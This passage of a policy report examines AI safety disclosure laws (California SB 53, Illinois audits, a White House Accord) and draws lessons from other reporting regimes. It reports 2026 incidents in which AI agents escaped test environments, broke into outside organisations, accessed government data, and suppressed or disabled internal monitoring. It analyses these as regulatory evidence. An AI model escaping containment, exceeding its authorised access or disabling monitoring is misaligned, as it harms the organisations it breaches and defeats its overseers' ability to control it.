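Illinois's audit and framework duties start together, so an auditor who began in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with an Illinois framework to examine. The first report covering a full year may not appear until 2029.

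A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 contained a similar rule, requiring yearly audits from 2030, but legislators had dropped it by September. The long lead time suggests that few organisations can do this work. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, two years earlier than the California draft's, and it is unclear whether there will be enough auditors by then.

### What the White House Accord adds

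On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the accord is worded as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", and the companies promise "robust internal controls". It also calls for an outside auditor and a board committee.

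These terms resemble those of the Illinois scheme, and they apply nationally and much sooner. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the agreement is nonbinding. If a company skipped its audit, the president could criticise it for breaking its promise to him, but no official could seek a penalty under the Accord. In Illinois, failing to have the audit done is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

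The Accord could still be useful if the companies hire auditors under it before 2028, because those auditors would have to work out what to examine and what counts as good evidence. Illinois could then use methods that auditors have already tried.

### How large the penalties are

A $1 million fine is a small cost for a large company. The table shows how many minutes of revenue would cover the fine for three hypothetical developers. This number is the fine divided by revenue per minute, which is yearly revenue divided by 525,600 (60 × 24 × 365). The first developer is right at the revenue threshold, and the second is the size of the company in the earlier filing calendar.

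| Yearly revenue | Revenue per minute | Time to earn $1 million | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $951 | 17.5 hours | $15 million |
| $2 billion | $3,805 | 4.4 hours | $60 million |
| $50 billion | $95,129 | 10.5 minutes | $1.5 billion |

The highest EU fine for the largest of these developers is 1,500 times California's highest penalty for a single violation. The smallest would face an EU maximum of €15 million, a fixed sum slightly above 3% of its revenue.

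These are maximums, and California's penalty must also depend on how severe the violation was. A regulator would be unlikely to impose 3% of turnover for one late document. The American figures, however, apply to each violation, so a developer that missed four quarterly summaries could face up to $4 million in California. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount in 42 minutes.

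A small fine can matter if it brings something worse, such as a public finding that a company lied to the state, which customers and investors may care about more than the money. But at that scale, a company that delayed a release by a week to finish a test it had promised could lose almost $1 billion in sales, if the delay cost it a full week's revenue. The penalty for breaking its framework would be 0.1% of that. The delay would actually cost much less than a week's revenue, since existing products would keep selling, but even a much smaller loss would far exceed the penalty.

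### Testing the definition against the 2026 incidents

Three events in 2026 show what these reporting duties reveal. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

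The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had left their testing environments and broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

The third event was the earliest, but it was the last to become known. In June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, in an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

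Most people would call all three events serious, but a developer had to report them to California only if they fit one of the four kinds of event that SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident. The table checks each event against each kind. Every entry is an interpretation of the statute's text based on public facts, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Part of the definition | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Australian websites |
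|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or bodily injury | Not met, as nobody has reported an injury | Not met, for the same reason | Not met, for the same reason |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Not met unless the damage exceeded $1 billion | Not met unless the damage exceeded $1 billion | Not met unless the damage exceeded $1 billion |
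| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Control was lost, but without a reported injury | The same | The same |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable | Arguable | Depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI |

The $1 billion in the second row excludes any fall in a company's share value but includes damage to intangible property. Stolen data could therefore count, though nobody has publicly estimated a loss from such a theft at close to that size.

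The fourth row is the difficult one. This provision of SB 53 requires no injury, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) leaves it out, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and materialised catastrophic risk. The provision excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. If OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking ability rather than whether its models would deceive their developer, the exclusion may not apply.

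A lawyer for the developer could reasonably argue that leaving a closed environment is not necessarily deception. The lawyer could also argue that the breach would have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is a lot to infer from an intrusion with no reported injuries. OpenAI's own description of the attack weakens the second argument. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

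Politicians have mostly treated the law as not covering these events. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that view of the OpenAI breach but says Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced SB 53, calls that view a mistake. In September, Governor Newsom told agencies to consider widening the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which suggests he doubted the current wording was enough. Neither statement is a formal interpretation of the Act.

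A less famous discovery fits the fourth part better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the complaint quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did so during ordinary work, they subverted the company's monitoring outside a test. It would still be debatable whether they used deception and whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

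Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot find out whether either company filed one anyway, though California's first yearly totals may give a clue.

SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell the victim. Even if the Australian access had been reportable, the 15-day report would have gone to an office in California. To find out, the Australian government would have depended on that office, some other law or OpenAI's own decision to tell it.

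### Which filing could have given an earlier warning

A transparency report would not have helped much with the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models involved had not been released, so no such report on it was due. The safety framework describes a company's general approach and might not have changed for a year. The remaining document that might have helped is the quarterly internal-use summary.

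Suppose OpenAI had filed its 2026 summaries on the timetable New York has since chosen, 30 days after each quarter.

| Quarter | Due | What the summary could have covered |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | April 30 | How well the company contained and monitored its agents before the known incidents |
| April to June | July 30 | The same, nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, but not the Australian access, which it had yet to discover |
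| July to September | October 30 | All of it, including the Australian access, after OpenAI had already told the Australian government |

A list of incidents would therefore have arrived too late each time. Faster deadlines would not have helped without earlier detection, because OpenAI could not report in July what it did not learn until August.

The April summary could have been useful if it described the safeguards in checkable terms. NPR reports that after the breach, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A summary stating what share of test runs the company monitored, and whether its safety team considered that enough, would have exposed this weakness nearly three months before the breach. An official could then have asked when the company planned to fix it. She might have achieved nothing more without the power to compel a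 better answer, but the company would have found it harder to call the problem unforeseeable.

It is uncertain whether SB 53 required such a description. The summary covers "internal use" of frontier models, a term the Act does not define, so a developer could argue that testing a model is different from using it. The term is probably better read as including testing, because the Act's list of framework topics treats a model circumventing oversight as a risk of internal use, and a model can also do that during a test. Cal OES could settle the question for most companies by stating in its filing instructions that internal use includes testing.

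Anthropic's evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so a summary for the second quarter could have included the three breaches only if the company had found them by then. A statement in April about how the company kept test environments separate from the open internet would have been more likely to prompt a useful question.

Companies have often been slow to disclose these events even after finding them. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI and others often revealed breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On September 16, OpenAI published a new disclosure framework, promising to lean towards transparency when unsure how significant an incident was. That is a better rule than SB 53's, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

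### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53. The group alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

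This dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a developer's duty to follow its own framework. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and benefited from the ambiguity. A court might interpret unclear promises against the company that drafted them, as courts often do with contracts, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

The Hugging Face breach drew a stronger response. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI about its testing and safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena around the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)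 describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents.

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer statute, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and that unsafe testing created a public nuisance. As IBTimes UK describes the complaint, he does not accuse the company of breaching SB 53.

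Using the consumer statute makes sense because it covers unfair and deceptive business practices generally, while SB 53's ban on false statements is narrower. The state therefore does not have to prove that anything was a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident.

Suing under the consumer law could lead to smaller fines than SB 53 allows, however. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every two minutes. If all 80 had been reportable under SB 53 and the company had reported none, the maximum fine would have been $80 million. Courts can count violations of the consumer law in other ways, such as by the number of misleading communications, which could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants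 OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to test its models safely in future, and those orders would probably matter more than the fines.

Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 occasions during testing on which OpenAI lost control of its agents, a count that the company itself had given his office. NPR says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure came out through an investigation, and if OpenAI had already given it to the Office of Emergency Services in a quarterly summary, nobody outside the two organisations would know.

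Bonta's office says OpenAI left detailed questions unanswered, stonewalled the investigation and discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. If a state attorney general has trouble getting answers with a subpoena, an emergency office without one will probably do no better.

OpenAI disputes this account, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the Attorney General. He also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, so the problem does extend beyond OpenAI. That would not excuse any misleading statements the state proves, but it is a good reason to place the same reporting duty on every developer instead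 of relying on lawsuits against the one whose failure is best known.

### What Carnegie and California proposed in November

In August, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, connects the request to the Hugging Face breach. The proposed requirement would plausibly cover all three 2026 events, and it would apply before anyone was hurt. The law would also need to require developers to report what they find.

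Ziosi and colleagues published their recommendations on November 10. Besides stronger evaluation, they want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They also point out that the statute doesn't specify how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. A wider definition of an incident will bring in more reports, and an office that cannot sort them may miss important ones.

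Since contributing to the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, and Chen has moved to the state office that will apply the law. These moves don't discredit the report, since its writers did the work before changing jobs, but they show how small the pool of experts is. The same few people may end up writing the rules, following them and checking compliance.

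California's own proposals go much further. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) started the work in September. The Government Operations Agency prepared the proposals with the Office of Emergency Services and a panel of four outside experts, and Newsom presented them on November 18. Under the central change, as summarised in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

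| Current weakness | Proposal |
|---|---|
| The definition of an incident leaves out most losses of control | Expand the incidents that developers must report |
| Developers have 15 days to report | Shorten this to 48 hours |
| Auditors depend on the companies that hire them | License auditors, and consider having state officials assign the work |
| Regulators may see only redacted findings | Give regulators the unredacted findings |
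| Contractors and former employees lack whistleblower protection | Extend the protection to them |
| The state cannot stop a dangerous model itself | Allow an immediate emergency shutdown order |

Assigning auditors would remove much of the soft pressure that Saurous described, because a company could no longer reward a friendly auditor with another contract. Licensing alone would help less. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, but a lenient report is hard to tell from a report on a company that behaved well.

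The 48-hour deadline needs a clear starting point. If the clock had started when OpenAI learned of the Australian access in August, OpenAI would have had to notify the state within two days, but the delay could have been much longer if the clock started only once the company had confirmed what happened. New York's test, which starts the clock when a developer can reasonably believe an incident occurred, is safer to copy.

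Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. This figure would suit a recurring report well because it can change a lot within a quarter, and officials would learn from a sharp rise that a company was using its models for more of its research. The state would need to define how to count this computing power, since most companies run the same chips for many purposes.

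The shutdown power is the most drastic proposal and the one officials would use least. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court. Afterwards, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its guidance. Officials would need to know a good deal about the model before an emergency to use this power well, which is a strong reason to make the quarterly summaries informative.

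In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The agency must publish criteria for these organisations by May 1, 2027, and finish key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). California could therefore have approved assessors around the time Illinois developers start looking for auditors.

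The November recommendations are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until December 7. Legislators would also have to decide who pays for the extra work. The proposals include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If the Office of Emergency Services received unredacted audits and more incident reports, sooner, it would need its own budget to read them.

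## When compulsory disclosure changes conduct and when it becomes ritual

No AI reporting duty has been in force long enough for researchers to measure whether it makes developers behave better. Water suppliers, mine owners, factories and manufacturers have had to report for much longer. Some improved, while others produced years of documents that seem to have changed very little.

### Yearly water reports

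In 1996, the US Congress required water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants in the water and any breaches of federal limits. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as publishing it in a local newspaper.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that mailing the reports to customers reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. In a later summary, Bennear and Olmstead put the fall in more serious health violations at 40% to 57%. Large suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years, so each avoided roughly one violation every five to seven years.

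*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) repeated the Massachusetts study with 46,900 suppliers nationwide. It matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones serving 500 people or fewer, which had to provide a report only on request. Publication cut health-based violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least four years. Mailing the report had no clear additional effect, so mailing may explain less of the Massachusetts result than it first appeared to.

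The national result has some weaknesses. State governments correctly reported only about 76% of health-based violations to the federal database. The effect also disappears in one version of the analysis that excludes suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, so larger suppliers may account for much of it. Earlier research in Massachusetts found suppliers sampling their water strategically to avoid recording violations, and the national study could not test for this.

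The researchers have changed their minds about why the reports worked. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected political pressure. They doubted that suppliers learned anything from compiling the reports, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. But in the national study, the effect hardly varied with customers' income, education or politics, and Baker and colleagues concluded that suppliers had probably learned to run their systems better.

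That explanation is incomplete, because the smallest suppliers also had to prepare a report but improved less. Suppliers may have been more careful when they expected others to see the figures. Few customers can have understood those figures. Vedachalam and Nicholas examined 268 reports in *Poor accessibility of water utilities’ consumer confidence reports* and found that suppliers of every size communicated risks poorly. But officials did sometimes check the reports. Massachusetts penalised three small suppliers for significant errors in theirs, according to *Three Franklin County Public Water Systems Are Penalized*.

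### Two rules from one statute

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a banking law, contained two unrelated reporting duties that had very different results. One concerned mine safety and followed an explosion that killed 29 miners in West Virginia in April 2010. It requires mine owners that file accounts with the SEC to list their serious safety citations in those accounts and to report any order about an imminent danger within four business days.

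None of this information was new, because the mine-safety regulator usually put it on its website within a day. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore test whether it mattered where the information appeared. It compared mines owned by the 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC.

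Citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines, relative to the others. As safety improved, coal miners produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The two groups had followed similar trends for the previous decade and had reacted alike to a 2006 law that also came after fatal accidents. This makes it less likely that the explosion itself caused the difference by alarming the covered companies more than other owners.

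Investors seem to have provided some of the pressure. When a company reported an imminent-danger order, its share price fell 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $4.1 million, about four times the most California can fine a developer for one violation of SB 53.

The other duty concerned minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups profited from mining. Since 2014, companies that use tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold have had to report each year on where the minerals came from. GAO estimates that in 2023, 62% of the companies that investigated in depth still could not determine their source.

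GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no empirical evidence that the SEC's conflict minerals disclosure rule had reduced violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and reported that the rule was associated with a spread of violence in some areas. Reducing violence is a demanding test, because company reports alone cannot end a war. But the reports also did not reliably inform readers. According to New Security Beat, among companies that investigated the source of their minerals, the share that traced them to the region fell from 35% in 2018 to 17% in 2019, and the SEC's staff could not explain why.

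In GAO's *Conflict Minerals* review of the 2022 reports, industry representatives said that some companies might be filing incomplete reports, or none, because they did not expect the SEC to act. Mine owners had less room to do this because government inspectors had already recorded their violations. The owners could also improve their figures by making their own mines safer.

### Whether reported pollution really fell

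The Toxics Release Inventory is harder to classify. Since 1987, American factories that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals have had to report how much they release. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the inventory, presented the program as a great success.

Nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers cannot compare pollution before and after the duty began. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) examined other possible explanations for the decline in toxic releases at oil refineries. The refineries did become cleaner, and not by switching to chemicals outside the inventory. But their toxic releases fell together with ordinary air pollutants, which the government already limited, so much of the improvement was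 apparently a by-product of complying with those limits.

Refineries in states with their own targets for toxic chemicals were also cleaner. Bui concludes that disclosure probably helped mainly because state and local governments used the data to regulate more strictly. Earlier studies had credited investors, because the shares of heavily polluting companies fell when the data came out. But every company's data came out on the same day, so unrelated news could have moved all their shares together. After allowing for this, Bui found no significant effect on petroleum companies' share prices.

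Some of the reported reductions may not have happened. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported falls did not always show up in the air. They also tested whether the reported figures looked natural, using Benford's law. In many large sets of measurements, the share of figures that begin with the digit d is about:

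log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In many large sets of measurements, about 30% of the figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Factories' reported releases of lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern, which suggests that the factories were not estimating them accurately. This does not prove fraud, because careless guesses could also fail the test. The test would be little use on a single AI developer's quarterly summary, which might contain only a dozen percentages.

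Self-reported figures can also make a factory look worse than it is. ProPublica investigated and found that there was no dangerous pollution hot spot around Portland, although the inventory had suggested one. Reporters, regulators and residents need a way to check a figure before they act on it.

### Statements on modern slavery

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they do to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains, but a company can lawfully state that it did nothing.

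The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre assessed more than 16,000 modern slavery statements over five years and found that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply. The UK government had imposed no penalties and obtained no injunctions. *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022), a Financial Reporting Council review, found that about one company in ten had no statement and that only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read. Longer statements often contained more standard phrases but no more information.

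Companies appear to learn what to write from one another. In *Transparency in Supply Chains (TISC)*, Pinnington, Meehan and Benstead analysed 190 statements and found that companies followed each other's reporting standards. The companies concentrated on internal matters that were cheap to address, and reported very little action to find abuse among their suppliers.

More practice has not solved the problem. Osborne Clarke's *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?* cites government data showing that the share of companies setting goals fell from over three-quarters in 2023 to just over half in 2024–25. Gad and Young (2026) observe in *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement* that most companies draft the statement, get board approval, post it online and move on.

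These studies mostly judge the statements, and a company that publishes a poor statement might still treat its workers well. But a parliamentary committee that examined the results was also unconvinced, and one of its members writes in a report by CCLA, an investment manager, that the duty had not been effective in preventing forced labour. The committee wanted Parliament to ban imports linked to forced labour and to require companies to investigate their supply chains.

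### What the successful duties had in common

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) explains these differences with an "action cycle". A law compels an organisation to publish information. Readers notice it, understand it and change what they do. The organisation then notices their response and changes its conduct. The cycle can fail at any of these steps.

The simplest example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants must display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Customers see the grade when they choose where to eat, and restaurants with poor grades lose money. Hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Reports on medical errors in hospitals achieved much less, because errors are hard to define and count, and patients often cannot choose their hospital.

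A reporting duty changes conduct, rather than becoming ritual, when the reader can compare the data and has the power to act, and when the reader's response has consequences for the reporter.

| Duty | Who could act | Whether readers could compare the data | What the reporter felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water reports | Regulators; customers could complain but hardly switch supplier | Yes, as breaches of common legal limits | Possibly fear of exposure |
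| Mine-safety records | Investors and safety inspectors | Yes, as inspectors' citations | A lower share price |
| Toxics inventory | State and local governments | Partly, as each factory made its own estimates | Stricter regulation |
| Modern slavery statements | Customers, investors and a minister who could seek an injunction | Hardly, as companies chose what to report | Very little |
| Conflict-minerals reports | Customers, investors and the SEC | Partly, as many companies could not name a source | Apparently very little |

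The water reports fit this account least well, since customers had few ways to respond. Fung and colleagues partly explain this by observing that organisations often act before readers do. Some manufacturers, for example, promised large pollution cuts almost a year before the first toxics data came out. A company may act because it expects readers to object, though that expectation could fade if nobody ever does.

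Water suppliers, mines and refineries, where reporting duties were more successful, also had to meet enforceable standards set by somebody else, so their reports made existing violations more visible or helped officials regulate. Frontier AI developers mostly write their own standards, so these successes are weaker evidence for laws like SB 53 than they first appear.

California's quarterly internal-use summaries currently meet none of the three conditions. The Office of Emergency Services cannot compel an answer, the law prescribes no common measures, and a developer faces no response unless an official decides to write. In New York, DIGIT could at least require common measures. Confidential reports could still change conduct, because a developer may take one official who asks detailed questions more seriously than thousands of people who could read a public report but never do.

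Developers' public safety frameworks have more potential readers, including business customers, who can switch to another company's model much more easily than a household can change its water supplier. But each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, which makes the frameworks hard to compare. Customers also have limited reason to compare them. A bank that wants a model to answer routine queries will care whether the answers are correct, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

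Developers sometimes respond to criticism about their frameworks. OpenAI publicly answered the Midas Project's allegation that it had broken its own rules. The Midas Project is a specialist group that had compared OpenAI's framework with its conduct, which few customers would do.

The closest evidence on frameworks comes from *Are management-based regulations effective?*, a study of laws that set no limit on pollution but required factories to analyse and plan for their own risks. Fourteen states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Among about 31,000 factories, those covered by the laws reduced their releases more than the others. This is encouraging for SB 53, which similarly requires companies to write their own plans. But the factories' success could be measured in a common unit, pounds of chemicals released. The factories also reported those figures themselves, so some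 of the reduction may not have been real.

### How a report becomes a ritual

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often create formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. If a structure gets in the way, managers keep it separate from what staff do. An AI developer might set up a safety committee and write a policy while its engineers keep releasing models as before. Managers then have a reason to discourage close inspection, which would reveal the gap.

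Inspectors do not always close this gap. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors come to check an organisation's system of controls because the work itself is often too large or technical to inspect. Organisations respond by producing procedures, forms and signatures that are easy to audit. An auditor in Illinois could confirm that a developer held every safety meeting it promised without learning whether anyone at those meetings could have stopped a release.

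A report can become a ritual without anyone being cynical, through reasonable decisions about how to spend time. A safety team might spend weeks on its first quarterly summary, and the state might acknowledge it without asking any questions. The next quarter, the team is busy with a new model, so a lawyer updates the old text. The state official reviewing it sees little new and spends less time reading. By the second year, the company has moved the job to its compliance department and the official has other priorities. Something similar happened under the Results Act, when federal managers used performance data mostly to refine their measures.

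Companies have more reason to write a careful summary when the official reading it is likely to ask questions. As a rough example, suppose a careful summary takes 200 hours of staff time and a copied one takes 20, but a question that exposes the copying forces the company to spend 600 hours repairing the damage. Copying saves time on average only if the chance of such a question is below 30% (the 180 hours saved divided by the 600 lost). Some staff will do careful work regardless, but a reporting duty should not depend on that.

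### Why a routine report may still be useful

A report may be worth requiring even if nobody reads it. A developer has to keep logs to state what share of sessions its monitors covered, and an investigator may need those logs years later. The developer must also assign someone to collect the figures, and that person has a reason to ask engineers awkward questions. If the report turns out to be false, prosecutors can compare its dated statements with the developer's records.

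The toxics inventory supports this argument. Its first year of data was unreliable, but governments later found it useful enough to regulate with. If a legislature had abolished it after a year or two, governments could not have used it that way.

The benefits of reporting depend on what the report contains. A copied sentence about "robust monitoring" brings few benefits, and an empty report can do harm if legislators conclude from it that somebody is already supervising the risk. Routine reporting is therefore easiest to defend when the law requires specific figures, even if nobody studies them every quarter.

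### Five signs of ritual and how to measure them

| Sign | Measure | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The text repeats | Share of five-word sequences that also appear in the previous report | Headings and definitions should stay the same |
| The developer never admits missing a target | Targets reported as missed ÷ targets due | Few targets have come due |
| The recipient asks nothing | Substantive questions ÷ reports received | The reports are unusually complete |
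| No decision cites the report | Decisions citing it ÷ decisions to which it was relevant | People used it without citing it |
| Late filing has no consequence | Late reports followed by a written notice ÷ all late reports | The recipient had agreed to a short extension |

To measure repetition, an analyst lists every run of five consecutive words in the new report and counts how many also appear in the old one. "We monitored 97% of sessions with Model X" has four such runs. If next quarter's sentence changes only the figure, to 96%, just one of the four matches, because the other three contain the figure. A report therefore scores as less repetitive when the developer updates its numbers, even if the wording stays the same.

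AI developers can defeat a check for repeated wording more easily than most companies can, because their models can reword an old report in seconds. An analyst should therefore also count how many checkable figures have changed since the previous report.

The table below applies the measures to an invented developer that sent a state eight quarterly summaries. The analyst removed headings and standard definitions before comparing the text.

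| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | 984 of 1,200 five-word sequences in an average summary | 82% |
| Changed figures | 2 of 15 in an average summary | 13% |
| Missed targets | 0 of 16 | 0% |
| Substantive questions | 0 about 8 summaries | None |
| Decisions citing a summary | 0 of 5 model releases and 0 of 2 yearly state reports | 0% |
| Notices about late filing | 0 after 3 late summaries (6, 11 and 24 days late) | 0% |

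The perfect record on targets is suspicious. A developer with an independent 80% chance of meeting each target would meet all 16 only about 3% of the time, and even with a 95% chance for each, it would do so about 44% of the time. The developer may therefore have set very easy targets or failed to report a miss.

These numbers suggest that the reporting has become a ritual, but they do not prove it. An investigator could ask the company for the source of one figure, such as the share of sessions monitored. The company may be reporting honestly, even if the report is dull, if it quickly produces a log that matches. If nobody there knows where the number came from, the report probably no longer reflects what the company does.

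The state is partly responsible in this example, since it asked no questions and ignored three late filings. Outsiders would not notice, because the summaries are confidential. The state could publish these measures without publishing the summaries, combining several developers' figures if a single company's were too sensitive. A legislative committee could then ask why nobody had questioned a report in two years.

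### Expiry dates

One remedy is to abolish reports that nobody uses. Congress tried this with the *Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995*. Senator Carl Levin said in the Congressional Record that the bill would eliminate or modify more than 200 reporting requirements. It would also make regular reports to Congress expire after four years, so anyone who wanted to keep one would have to persuade Congress to act.

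The Act also required the president to list reports that he considered unnecessary or wasteful. U.S. Budget's *Identification of Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports* listed more than 400, based on information from the agencies that had to write them. Relying on those agencies was convenient, but an agency may dislike a report because it is embarrassing rather than useless. In 1998, Congress abolished 120 reports and modified 11, according to U.S. Budget's *Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports to Congress*. Even if all of these came from the president's list, Congress acted on less than a third of it.

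The automatic expiry also ended reports that people wanted. The Federal Reserve's duty to report to Congress twice a year on monetary policy lapsed in 2000, and Congress restored it that December. In 2004, a Social Security law exempted further reports from the expiry rule, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Congress could save these reports because somebody noticed, but a less prominent one might have disappeared without anyone objecting until they needed it.

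*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry 2002) explains that expiry laws usually combine the threat of abolition with a systematic review. When the government searched for wasteful reports, it relied heavily on the people who wrote them. An AI law should instead consult the people who read the reports, and it should let individual questions expire rather than the whole duty. For example, a question could lapse after three years unless the office receiving the answers recorded a use for them or a reason to keep asking. Questions about rare dangers, such as loss of control of a model, should be exempt because the answers may go unused for years before they matter.

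### Shared reading, replies and random checks

Merging the filings for California, New York and Illinois would save officials more time than it would save developers, who can already send much the same summary to all three. If each summary takes two days to review, ten developers filing quarterly create 80 working days of review a year in one state and 240 across all three. One shared team would save 160 of those days. California might first have to change its law, because SB 53 does not expressly allow its office to share these summaries. With a shared team, one careless reviewer could miss a problem for all three states, so each state should keep the right to ask its own questions.

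The states could spend half of the saved time on mandatory replies. Within 30 days, the team would have to name a figure it had examined and either ask a question about it or explain why it had no questions. The developer would then have 30 days to answer. Under the earlier calculation, this could easily raise the chance of an awkward question above 30%. Officials can copy old replies too, so legislators should ask each year how many questions led a developer to correct or explain a figure.

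The other 80 days would be enough for eight random checks of ten days each, in which inspectors would examine logs and interview the staff responsible for a summary. If the team chose eight of the year's 40 summaries at random, each developer would have about a 61% chance of at least one check within a year and an 85% chance within two years. A developer that has just passed a check should remain eligible for selection, so that it could not relax afterwards. DIGIT could try to introduce such checks through its power to make rules, but California's office would need the legislature to give it access to developers' records.
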